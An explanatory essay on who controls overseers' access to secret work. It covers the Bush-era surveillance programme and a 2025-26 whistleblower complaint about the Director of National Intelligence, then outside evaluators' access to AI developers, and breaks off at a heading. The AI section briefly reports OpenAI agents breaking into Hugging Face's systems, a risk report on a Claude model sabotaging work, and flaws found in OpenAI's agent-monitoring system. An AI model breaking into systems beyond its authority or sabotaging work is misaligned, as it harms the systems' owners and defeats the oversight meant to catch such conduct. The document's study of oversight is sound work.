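Hayden told the NSA's inspector general that he and other agency leaders had pressed the White House from the start to keep all three branches informed. The White House kept control over who was briefed even after the programme became public. Harman said that on 17 December 2005 she asked Hayden to brief the full House Intelligence Committee, and he agreed, provided the White House approved. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, accepted at first but called back an hour later to cancel. She took the request to Cheney, who, she said, "turned me down flat".

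The White House gave way in stages, first providing some information to the intelligence committees in February 2006. Harman told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that this was less detailed than the leaders' briefings but gave members their first chance "to have a clue". On 17 May, NSA officials briefed both full committees for the first time. The senators present included Evan Bayh, whose father Birch had suggested the small leadership group in 1980. Evan Bayh said the NSA had given them quite a bit of information, but "How comprehensive it is, I can't say."

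Rockefeller's letter had been public for five months by then and may have added to the pressure, but the timing points to a more immediate cause. Bush had nominated Hayden to run the CIA, and his Senate committee hearing was the next day. According to the press release *Senator Roberts Convinces White House*, Roberts had insisted that every member of his committee needed the information for that hearing. The White House needed the committee's support for its nominee, which probably gave Roberts more leverage than Rockefeller had when he wrote to Cheney.

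## What happened when the government's own lawyers, judges and investigators were denied access?

Senator Rockefeller had no lawyer to consult about the President's Surveillance Program. The executive branch had thousands, but for the programme's first 19 months the White House gave access to only one lawyer from the office that normally writes the government's legal opinions. When it gave his successors access, they found serious mistakes in his work, and several of the country's top law enforcement officials nearly resigned over how to handle them.

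The White House also kept out most of the judges on the surveillance court, the prosecutors in terrorism cases and, in 2006, the Justice Department's ethics investigators. Congress took no part in any of these decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from an unclassified report that the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI published in July 2009, after Congress ordered a review. They interviewed about 200 people and read the President's authorisations and the legal opinions behind them. But five former senior officials declined to be interviewed or did not reply, including Attorney General John Ashcroft and David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer. The report therefore explains fairly well what went wrong, but much less well why the White House drew up the access list as it did. According to the Justice Department's Inspector General, agencies declassified parts of the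 longer secret version in April 2015, and more after the *New York Times* sued.

### One lawyer's opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the President and the Attorney General on hard legal questions. Its lawyers normally check each other's opinions closely before the office issues them. John Yoo, a deputy there, worked on the surveillance programme without that check because nobody else in the office had access to the programme from October 2001 until he left in May 2003.

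His superior, Jay Bybee, ran the office for most of that time without knowing what Yoo was doing. Bybee told investigators he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed" to find out from the press. The Senate had confirmed him to answer for the office's work, which he could not do for opinions he did not know existed. Neither he nor Alberto Gonzales, then White House Counsel, could explain how Yoo got the assignment. Outside the FBI, the only other Justice Department officials with access in this period were Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy.

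The legal approval also came before the legal analysis. Ashcroft certified the first authorisation "as to form and legality" in October 2001, on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo's first opinion directly supporting the programme is dated 2 November.

No law required Ashcroft's signature, but others relied on it. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, took it as assurance that the programme was lawful. Gonzales said the signature would reassure the private companies that were cooperating, and that for "purely political considerations" it would be valuable to have if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme. So the White House expected overseers to give weight to the Attorney General's approval, but it limited the legal help he had in deciding whether to approve the programme.

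Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy, Larry Thompson, and his chief of staff, David Ayres, access to the program, but it approved neither. Gonzales remembered Ashcroft complaining that this was "inconvenient", but said he never sensed that it affected the quality of the Justice Department's advice. The department's inspector general could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed, because Ashcroft refused an interview. The inspector general did hold him responsible for recognising that the work needed more lawyers, so the department's leadership shares some of the blame.

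### The errors in Yoo's opinions

FISA, a 1978 law, generally requires a court order for such surveillance. Yoo conceded that the Act "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" of conducting it, but argued that reading the Act this way would infringe the President's constitutional powers. In his view, it offered a "safe harbor", a procedure that protected the government if it chose to use it. He argued that courts should not read the Act as restricting the President's warrantless searches for national security unless Congress had clearly said so, which he thought it had not.

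That left the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Yoo compared the programme to border searches, employee drug tests and roadside checks for drunk drivers, all of which courts had allowed without a warrant. He added that no government interest was more compelling than the nation's security. He repeated essentially the same analysis in a second opinion in October 2002.

When Yoo left, the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department official, to replace him as the Attorney General's adviser on the programme. Jack Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel that October, and Philbin persuaded Addington to give Goldsmith access. Goldsmith was the first head of the office who could read its advice on the programme.

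The inspectors general describe several problems that the two men and their colleagues identified:

- FISA contains a section that lets the government conduct surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, and Yoo never mentioned it. The section suggests that Congress had thought about wartime surveillance and decided to limit it, which is awkward for an argument that Congress had made no clear statement.
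- Yoo did not discuss *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. It is a leading case on how far a President can go against the wishes of Congress, even as commander in chief.
- He did not accurately describe some of the activities that the President had authorised alongside the interception of international communications. An opinion that gets an activity wrong cannot show that the activity is legal.

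The first two mistakes were in the legal reasoning, and a colleague with access to the opinion could probably have caught them quickly. The factual mistake is more troubling, because Yoo made it despite having access. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the programme based on a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing, which he realised only when Philbin and later Goldsmith explained it to him.

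Wider access would not necessarily have stopped the programme. Goldsmith and Philbin advised Ashcroft to keep certifying it while they worked on a new analysis. They eventually defended much of it on a different ground, reading Congress's authorisation of military force after the September 11 attacks as express permission for targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda. But they could not find a legal basis for some other activities in the programme.

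### The confrontation of March 2004

In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington that the programme might not survive in its current form. Goldsmith then asked the White House to give James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, access to the programme, and it agreed in late January. Comey concluded that the concerns were well founded, and on 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed with him. Later that day Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, which left Comey as acting Attorney General a week before the President's authorisation expired.

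On 6 March, Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that certain activities should stop. The White House disagreed. At a meeting on 9 March, by Comey's account, Cheney warned him that he would be risking "thousands" of lives if he refused to recertify the programme. Comey said he could not support some of the activities unless the White House changed them. (The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that information from the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.)

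The White House briefed the congressional leaders on 10 March and invited nobody from the Justice Department. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's bedside in intensive care with the new authorisation in an envelope. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had reached the hospital first and told Ashcroft not to sign anything. According to Comey, Ashcroft stated his legal objections "in very strong terms" and then said his objections did not matter, because Comey was the Attorney General. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

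President Bush signed the authorisation the next morning, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Attorney General. In it, Bush asserted that his powers as commander in chief displaced FISA. Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the bureau from the programme and would resign if the President ordered the bureau to keep taking part without further legal advice from the Attorney General.

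Bush saw Comey and Mueller later that morning. Comey gathered from Bush's reaction that nobody had fully told the President about the department's objections, though White House staff had known about them for weeks. On 16 March Gonzales was still insisting that the President had settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. The next day Bush decided to modify some activities and end others that the department thought had no legal support.

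These lawyers changed a secret programme within months of learning about it, which Rockefeller's letter does not appear to have done. They knew more of the details than he did and could discuss them with each other. They could also withhold a signature that the White House wanted, and their resignations would have been hard to explain in public.

But they had this influence only because the White House had admitted them. It picked Philbin and agreed to requests to admit Goldsmith and Comey, presumably not expecting any of the three to object. An administration that expected objections could have kept them out, as this one had kept out Bybee.

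The Justice Department's inspector general said that relying on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment was "extraordinary and inappropriate". He found that the White House's strict controls had "undermined" the department's ability to do its legal work early in the programme. The sequence of events supports him, although an inspector general inside the department might be expected to think that its lawyers should have been consulted more. The department discovered the errors only after the White House let more department lawyers read the opinions.

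### Judges, prosecutors and oversight staff

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to consider the government's applications for surveillance orders. From January 2002 to January 2006, the executive gave only the court's presiding judge access to the classified program, first Royce Lamberth and then Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. Federal judges, like members of Congress, need no security clearance, so doubts about the other judges' trustworthiness were not what kept them out.

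This mattered because information from the programme could affect ordinary surveillance applications, and a judge who did not know the programme existed could not ask whether evidence came from surveillance that no court had approved. How the department and the court handled this was still classified in 2009, but the Justice Department's inspector general found the problem foreseeable. He concluded that the delay in telling anyone on the court, or in the department's office that dealt with the court, had "unnecessarily jeopardized" the relationship between the two. Even after some were told, too few judges and department lawyers had access, which left the work unevenly divided. He thought the government should have given access to more of them once the programme began to affect the court's work.

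The access list also caused a problem in criminal trials. Prosecutors have to give defendants certain evidence, including evidence that may help the defence, but they could not look for it in a programme they did not know existed. The Justice Department knew as early as 2002 that information from the programme might fall under this duty. It gave the question to Yoo in 2003, and the inspectors general found that no lawyer responsible for terrorism prosecutions had access until mid-2004.

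It is unclear whether any defendant went without evidence they should have had. In 2009, more than two years after the programme had ended, the inspector general recommended that the department set up a procedure for identifying information from the programme in current and future cases, and that it carefully consider whether it had to re-examine past ones. These recommendations suggest that the department had still not fully dealt with the problem.

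From its creation in April 2005, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence prepared the terrorist threat assessments that the White House used to justify renewing the programme. Staff called these the "scary memos" and understood that a memo identifying a threat would probably lead to renewal. Meanwhile, the office's own oversight staff did not get timely access to the programme.

The limits also made the programme less useful. At the CIA, too few of the analysts and officers who might have used the information had access, while a disproportionate number of senior managers did. FBI agents received leads with too little detail and became frustrated. The limits kept out people who would have helped the programme succeed, which is some evidence that the White House did not restrict access mainly to avoid criticism. Fear of leaks probably explains much of the policy, but it gave the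 administration little reason to refuse access to the Attorney General's own deputy.

### The NSA found no intentional misuse

The NSA's inspector general judged the people who ran the programme more favourably, finding no evidence that anyone had intentionally misused it. His office examined the files on surveillance targets and tested a sample to see whether analysts had adequate reasons for choosing those targets. When Hayden explained the first authorisation to 80 or 90 employees, he told them they would do exactly what the President had approved "and not one photon or electron more". Staff received special training, and the agency's lawyers also monitored their work.

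This finding counts against the fear that analysts will use secret surveillance without a court order to spy on political opponents or former partners. Some overseers inside the NSA were on the short access list, so a short list does not rule out all checking.

The finding does not settle whether the programme was legal. The NSA's inspector general examined whether employees had followed the President's instructions, while Goldsmith and Philbin examined whether the President could lawfully give them. Employees could follow an order exactly and still do something Congress had forbidden. A search for intentional misuse also reveals little about honest mistakes. The inspector general worked inside the agency he was checking, though that alone is not a reason to think he was wrong.

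### The 2006 ethics inquiry

After the press revealed the surveillance in December 2005, members of Congress wanted to know whether Justice Department lawyers had acted properly in approving it. The department's Office of Professional Responsibility, created in 1975 after the Watergate scandal, handles such questions about its lawyers and can recommend disciplining them.

In January 2006, Representative Maurice Hinchey and other Democrats asked the Justice Department's ethics office to investigate the government's eavesdropping program, according to Government Executive's *Investigators denied clearances for probe of eavesdropping program*. The same month, Glenn Fine, the department's inspector general, declined a similar request because the ethics office handled questions about department lawyers' legal advice. H. Marshall Jarrett, who ran the ethics office, opened an inquiry and requested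 security clearances for himself and six staff.

He did not get them. Two senior officials told Government Executive that his investigators wanted only documents the department already had, such as its own legal opinions and internal communications. If so, giving the investigators access would not have required any other agency to share its secrets.

Jarrett complained repeatedly to the Deputy Attorney General, Paul McNulty. Hendin and Lambidakis's *Gonzales*, a CBS News report on these memos, lists people who received clearances while Jarrett waited, including "a large team of attorneys and agents" looking for whoever had leaked the programme to the *New York Times*, some of the lawyers handling lawsuits about it, and the five private citizens on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. On 21 April Jarrett wrote that nobody had ever prevented his office from starting or pursuing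 an investigation before. Michael Shaheen, who had run the office from its creation until 1997, said the same about his time there.

On 9 May Jarrett learned that his request had been refused, and he closed the inquiry. Some news reports date the closure to April, but Jarrett gave 9 May as the date of the refusal in his letter to Hinchey, so May is more likely. For two months officials would not say who had made the decision. On 18 July Senator Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked Gonzales, who was by then Attorney General. Gonzales replied that the President decided who had access to the programme.

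According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Blocked Internal Justice Probe of Wiretaps*, White House press secretary Tony Snow explained the President's decision by saying that a legal review involving the Attorney General already took place every 45 days, that the ethics office was "not the proper venue", and that national security required keeping the number of people with access small. Gonzales had also argued publicly that sharing too many details could make the surveillance less effective.

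Concern about the number of people with access is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to believe that seven more made the difference when a large team had just received access to hunt for the leaker. The existing reviews could not replace the inquiry, because the department's lawyers had carried them out and Jarrett wanted to know whether they had done so properly. Gonzales also maintained that the inspector general, Fine, was the right person to examine the lawyers' conduct, after Fine had already said that he was not. Together, Gonzales's view of the ethics office and Fine's view of his own would have left nobody to investigate.

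Specter suspected a double standard, with good reason. The administration cleared lawyers to defend the programme and agents to pursue its critics' source, but not the people who would examine its approval. It could fairly reply that lawyers cannot defend a secret programme in court without knowing what it is. The oversight board's access is stronger evidence in the administration's favour, because the board's members were also there to check on the government. But the board had a general interest in privacy, while the ethics office was investigating particular officials, including Gonzales.

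Despite Bush's refusal, the inspectors general reported in July 2009 that the ethics office was reviewing whether lawyers had broken professional standards in preparing the first opinions on the programme. It must by then have obtained at least some of the access it needed. Congress had required the Justice Department's inspector general to include the results in his own report, but he had to publish without them because the ethics office had not finished. Yoo had left the department six years earlier, so it could no longer discipline him as an employee, whatever the office found.

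### The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

Even someone who already has access to a secret may need the executive's help to tell Congress about it. An employee needed that help after complaining to the intelligence community's inspector general about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes" and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

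To take the complaint directly to the congressional intelligence committees, the complainant needed directions from Gabbard herself on how to contact them securely.

The dates come mainly from a letter that Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, sent to Congress. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* gives the fullest account of the letter. Some details about June 2025 come from Whistleblower Aid, which represents the complainant.

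| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee files the complaint. |
| 6 June | Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, finds that the allegations would be an "urgent concern" if true, but cannot tell whether they are credible. The complainant asks for directions on contacting the committees, and Johnson's office passes the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel. |
| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the allegation about the report not credible. She still cannot assess the one about the potential crime. |
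| June onwards | The inspector general's office asks for the directions at least once a month. |
| 16 October | Fox takes office as inspector general. |
| 1 December | Gabbard's new general counsel, Jack Dever, is able to read the complaint for the first time. |
| 4 December | Fox and Dever raise the request with Gabbard, who promises to act. Dever says the White House Counsel must first consider executive privilege. |
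| 30 January 2026 | Gabbard gives final approval for Fox to share the complaint with a small group of members. |
| 2 February | Fox carries the complaint to Congress by hand. |

Access rules caused part of the delay. Fox's office spent months seeking permission for lawyers in Gabbard's office to see the complaint, and Fox himself could not read it until late October. He also blamed a 43-day government shutdown, leadership changes and what he called "complexity in the classification". Fox said the underlying report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent complaint, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). The executive branch would normally brief the Gang of Eight on such material only orally.

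Gabbard denied obstructing anything and called the accusation a "blatant lie" (Martina, *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*). She said that the law's 21-day deadline for sending a complaint to Congress applies only when the inspector general finds it both urgent and apparently credible, and that nobody had told her before 4 December that the complainant was waiting for her directions. She said she then took "immediate action".

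Senator Mark Warner and other Democrats thought the deadline did apply. Andrew Bakaj, the complainant's lawyer, told CBS News that the process "does not take eight months".

Gabbard's argument about the 21 days is the stronger one if she describes the law correctly, because Johnson never found either allegation credible. Fox wrote that he would probably not have treated the complaint as urgent at all. But the complainant also had a right to go to the congressional committees directly. Johnson's finding on 6 June created that right, and according to CBS News her second finding three days later did not remove it. To use it, the complainant still needed directions from Gabbard, whether or not the complaint had merit.

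Gabbard's claim not to have known is plausible. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* reports that Fox's letter described the December meeting as the first time she had heard of the request. But her office had known since June, and Bakaj wrote to it again in November. After she promised to act, the directions took another eight weeks, at least partly because of the White House's review. She may have done nothing improper herself, but Congress did not receive the complaint for months while her office failed to answer.

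Fox had also recently worked for Gabbard as an adviser. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general, criticised Fox's appointment and pointed out that Gabbard had placed another of her top advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office on 9 May 2025. Greenblatt called it "deeply problematic" to put people with evident political loyalties in such an office. The worry is fair, but none of the coverage shows that Kirk influenced the handling of the complaint, and Johnson, a career official, was the first to find one of the allegations not credible.

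The dispute continued after the February delivery because the complaint had gone only to the Gang of Eight. When Bakaj offered to meet other lawmakers or their staff, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material, according to AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). The office told him that he might have other ways to appear before Congress, but not this one. The office had a real secret to protect, but as of 24 February it had still not given the complainant the directions needed for a lawful meeting, according to Senator Mark Warner's office.

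### Section 306

Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's proposed *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would limit this kind of delay. A complainant would still have to get directions from the Director, but could proceed without them if the Director did not provide them within seven calendar days of receiving the complainant's statement. The section would make the same change for CIA employees and the CIA's director.

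The Director can currently delay a complainant by not responding, but section 306 would let the complainant go to the committees without a response. If the rule had been in force in June 2025 and the request of 6 June had counted as the required statement, the complainant could have approached the committees on about 14 June, more than seven months before Gabbard gave her approval.

The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section as requiring inspectors general to provide the security guidance within seven days. The bill gives them no such duty. The difference matters because a complainant whose Director missed the deadline would need an inspector general's guidance to know how to proceed safely. The bill would normally prevail, but the committee could avoid the confusion by making the two texts agree.

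As drafted, section 306 would also leave a complainant with difficult choices on the eighth day, because it does not specify how to move a top-secret complaint without the agency's help or mention the criminal laws on mishandling secrets that Gabbard's general counsel cited. A cautious employee might keep waiting. A Director could also answer within the week with directions too restrictive to be of much use. The section would help the complaint reach the committees, but it would not oblige the executive to show them the intelligence report behind it, which the Gang of Eight was still waiting for in late February, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

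The bill is not yet law. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's chairman, introduced it on 20 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate's calendar. The House Intelligence Committee had approved its own version by late July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), but it is unclear whether that version contains anything like section 306. In November, ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* still described the House bill as approved only in committee, and there is no sign of a vote by the full Senate. Until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law, a Director who is the subject of a complaint has no fixed deadline for telling the complainant how to reach Congress.

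## Who decides which overseers see an AI developer's restricted projects?

AI developers also have restricted projects, which only employees and outsiders on an access list may know about or inspect. Directors, safety staff, government testers and outside evaluators all help check this work. In almost every arrangement publicly known by December 2026, the developer decided whom to admit and what to show them, and Congress set none of these limits.

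In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its internal systems to a team from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised similar access but has so far granted less.

### Restricted projects inside the company

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, worried about espionage, had adopted a practice called "tenting". While the company was developing o1, then codenamed Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the model in shared office space. A tent works much like an intelligence compartment, since even an employee the company generally trusts has to be on the list for that project. It is unclear who at OpenAI keeps these lists, or whether the lists have ever left out safety researchers who needed to be on them.

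Anthropic conceals some model names even from evaluators it has admitted. When METR studied the company's unreleased models in autumn 2026, it knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR understood that they had different codenames inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This probably mattered little where METR could see a model's results, but it could have made it harder to connect a model with an internal document or an employee's remark.

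OpenAI and Anthropic both give some safety staff a formal role in decisions about new models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence of dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force that year, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decision. Neither policy appears to settle whether safety staff can enter a restricted project on their own initiative. They may well be able to, and the lack of a written rule does not show that anyone has kept them out.

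### What directors and trustees are told

A company's directors are supposed to oversee its chief executive, but they depend on that person for much of what they know. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, gave the best-known account of how this can go wrong. In May 2024, she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

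In another case, reported by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before its release without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Nobody told OpenAI's directors, who found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

Toner had voted to remove Altman, so she had a reason to stress what he kept from her. Her ChatGPT example may also be the weakest, because OpenAI launched it as a research preview and few people there expected it to matter so much. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after she left, answered her by citing a law firm's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the board to act. But the firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust in Altman, and directors have some reason to lose trust when they learn about their company from Twitter and hallway conversations.

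OpenAI's management chose what to tell the board in these cases, and the directors have since gained stronger rights. Under the 2025 framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports and information from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also lets the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, observe meetings of the for-profit company's board and receive the same safety information as its directors.

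The right to require a report is most useful to someone who already knows what to ask about. The committee should soon have a source of information outside management. Transluce, a nonprofit research group that will assess some of OpenAI's safety tests, has agreed to send the committee its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce's staff can also take complaints about access directly to the committee, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

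Besides its board, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Under the 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to go ahead with a model after assessing its capabilities, they had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust before proceeding.

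The trustees had a right to hear about some important decisions, but Anthropic's own staff wrote the report they read. It is unclear whether a trustee can insist on access to a restricted project.

### Government testing before release

Governments decide who sees their own secrets, but to test unreleased AI models they need access from the developers. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their most advanced models before release. Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute to do this work. The institute is not a regulator, and no British law requires developers to give it access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access before release.

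Access improved later that year. The institute and its American counterpart published results from pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had since given the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance, which is far more than a customer would see.

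OpenAI provided all of this access voluntarily, and it could offer less next time. The institute and the developers appear not to have published their full agreements, so it is hard to tell what the testers can keep or who approves what they publish. The government chose the testers, an important difference from most of the private arrangements, but the developer still decides whether they get the model.

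### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR has reviewed several of them since 2025. Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and wrote the reports. It also showed METR much more than the public could see. For the first review, published in October 2025, Anthropic provided existing internal material, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees.

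In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR read the unredacted report, then assessed how much Anthropic had removed from the public version and whether its stated reasons were good (METR, 2026). This kind of outside review is useful because most readers can see that a passage is missing but can't judge whether it should have been removed.

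METR has used this access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about the risks of automating AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and other problems. METR's copy of the report included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and METR also had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

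A broader exercise that began in February 2026 covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators assured readers that they had noted any redacted information that was important to their conclusions. They sent the companies a draft as notice and did not ask for approval. But companies could also withdraw without this being made public, so readers could not be sure that every company that started had finished.

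Anthropic later invited METR to study how fast AI was speeding up the company's own research, gave it about 11 weeks of internal data (mid-August to late October 2026), and let it interview staff. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR accepts no pay for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

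Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers how far they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

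Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. The argument is serious, but it also suits a company with a lead to protect, and nobody can judge how much each reason mattered without reading what Anthropic removed.

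An earlier comparison suggests that redaction can give readers the wrong impression even when the public text is not false. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the episode, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Most readers of the public version would probably have guessed a lower number, and they needed someone with access to the private version to correct them.

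### METR and Redwood at OpenAI in summer 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate what the agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

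The investigators had more material than they could read, and wrote that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. More days on site would presumably have let them check more of it themselves. The magazine's criticism should be treated with some caution because its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators themselves acknowledged the weakness of relying on AI agents.

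On 28 July, before the findings came out, METR published an outline of the questions that outside investigators of an AI incident should answer and the access they might need. METR's *Featured Research* describes the findings, dated 26 August, as a "brief independent investigation".

METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate review of the system it uses to monitor its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they used OpenAI devices, which never left the building.

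OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, let OpenAI redact sensitive information from that summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI had a better case for secrecy here than usual, because the full report described weaknesses in a security system. The case for not telling readers whether OpenAI had removed anything seems weaker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

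METR had previously accepted company review of its published work. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist of assurances. He said none affected METR's conclusions, and he thought the review was reasonable for a public document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That reasoning is weaker now that developers present outside evaluation as a safeguard.

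### The September 2026 commitments and METR's access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its systems or records, instead of visiting for a few days or reviewing a finished report.

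The negotiations that followed were mostly about information. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. OpenAI had already published its expectations. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas the company wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for a developer to fix problems before publication. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access.

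Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

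Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes the three off-limits categories as material Anthropic may remove from publications. The categories could be both off-limits and removable, since METR might come across customer data it was never supposed to see.

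Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). These conversations may be as valuable as the access to documents. In Hagey's account, OpenAI's directors learned about the Indian test only because an employee decided to mention it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company says it therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their evidence and conclusions. It has compared this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two are similar in their daily access, but a bank does not choose its examiners.

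Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company has planned three tiers, with METR alone in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing only the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has had early talks with Hugging Face.

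METR's report on research speed came out three weeks after this announcement, but it is a poor test of the new terms. McCandlish said the work began well before the commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Anthropic might not have been able to redact the report so heavily under the narrower rights it now claims. METR's first risk assessment from inside the company should show whether this is true.

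### OpenAI's embedded assessors

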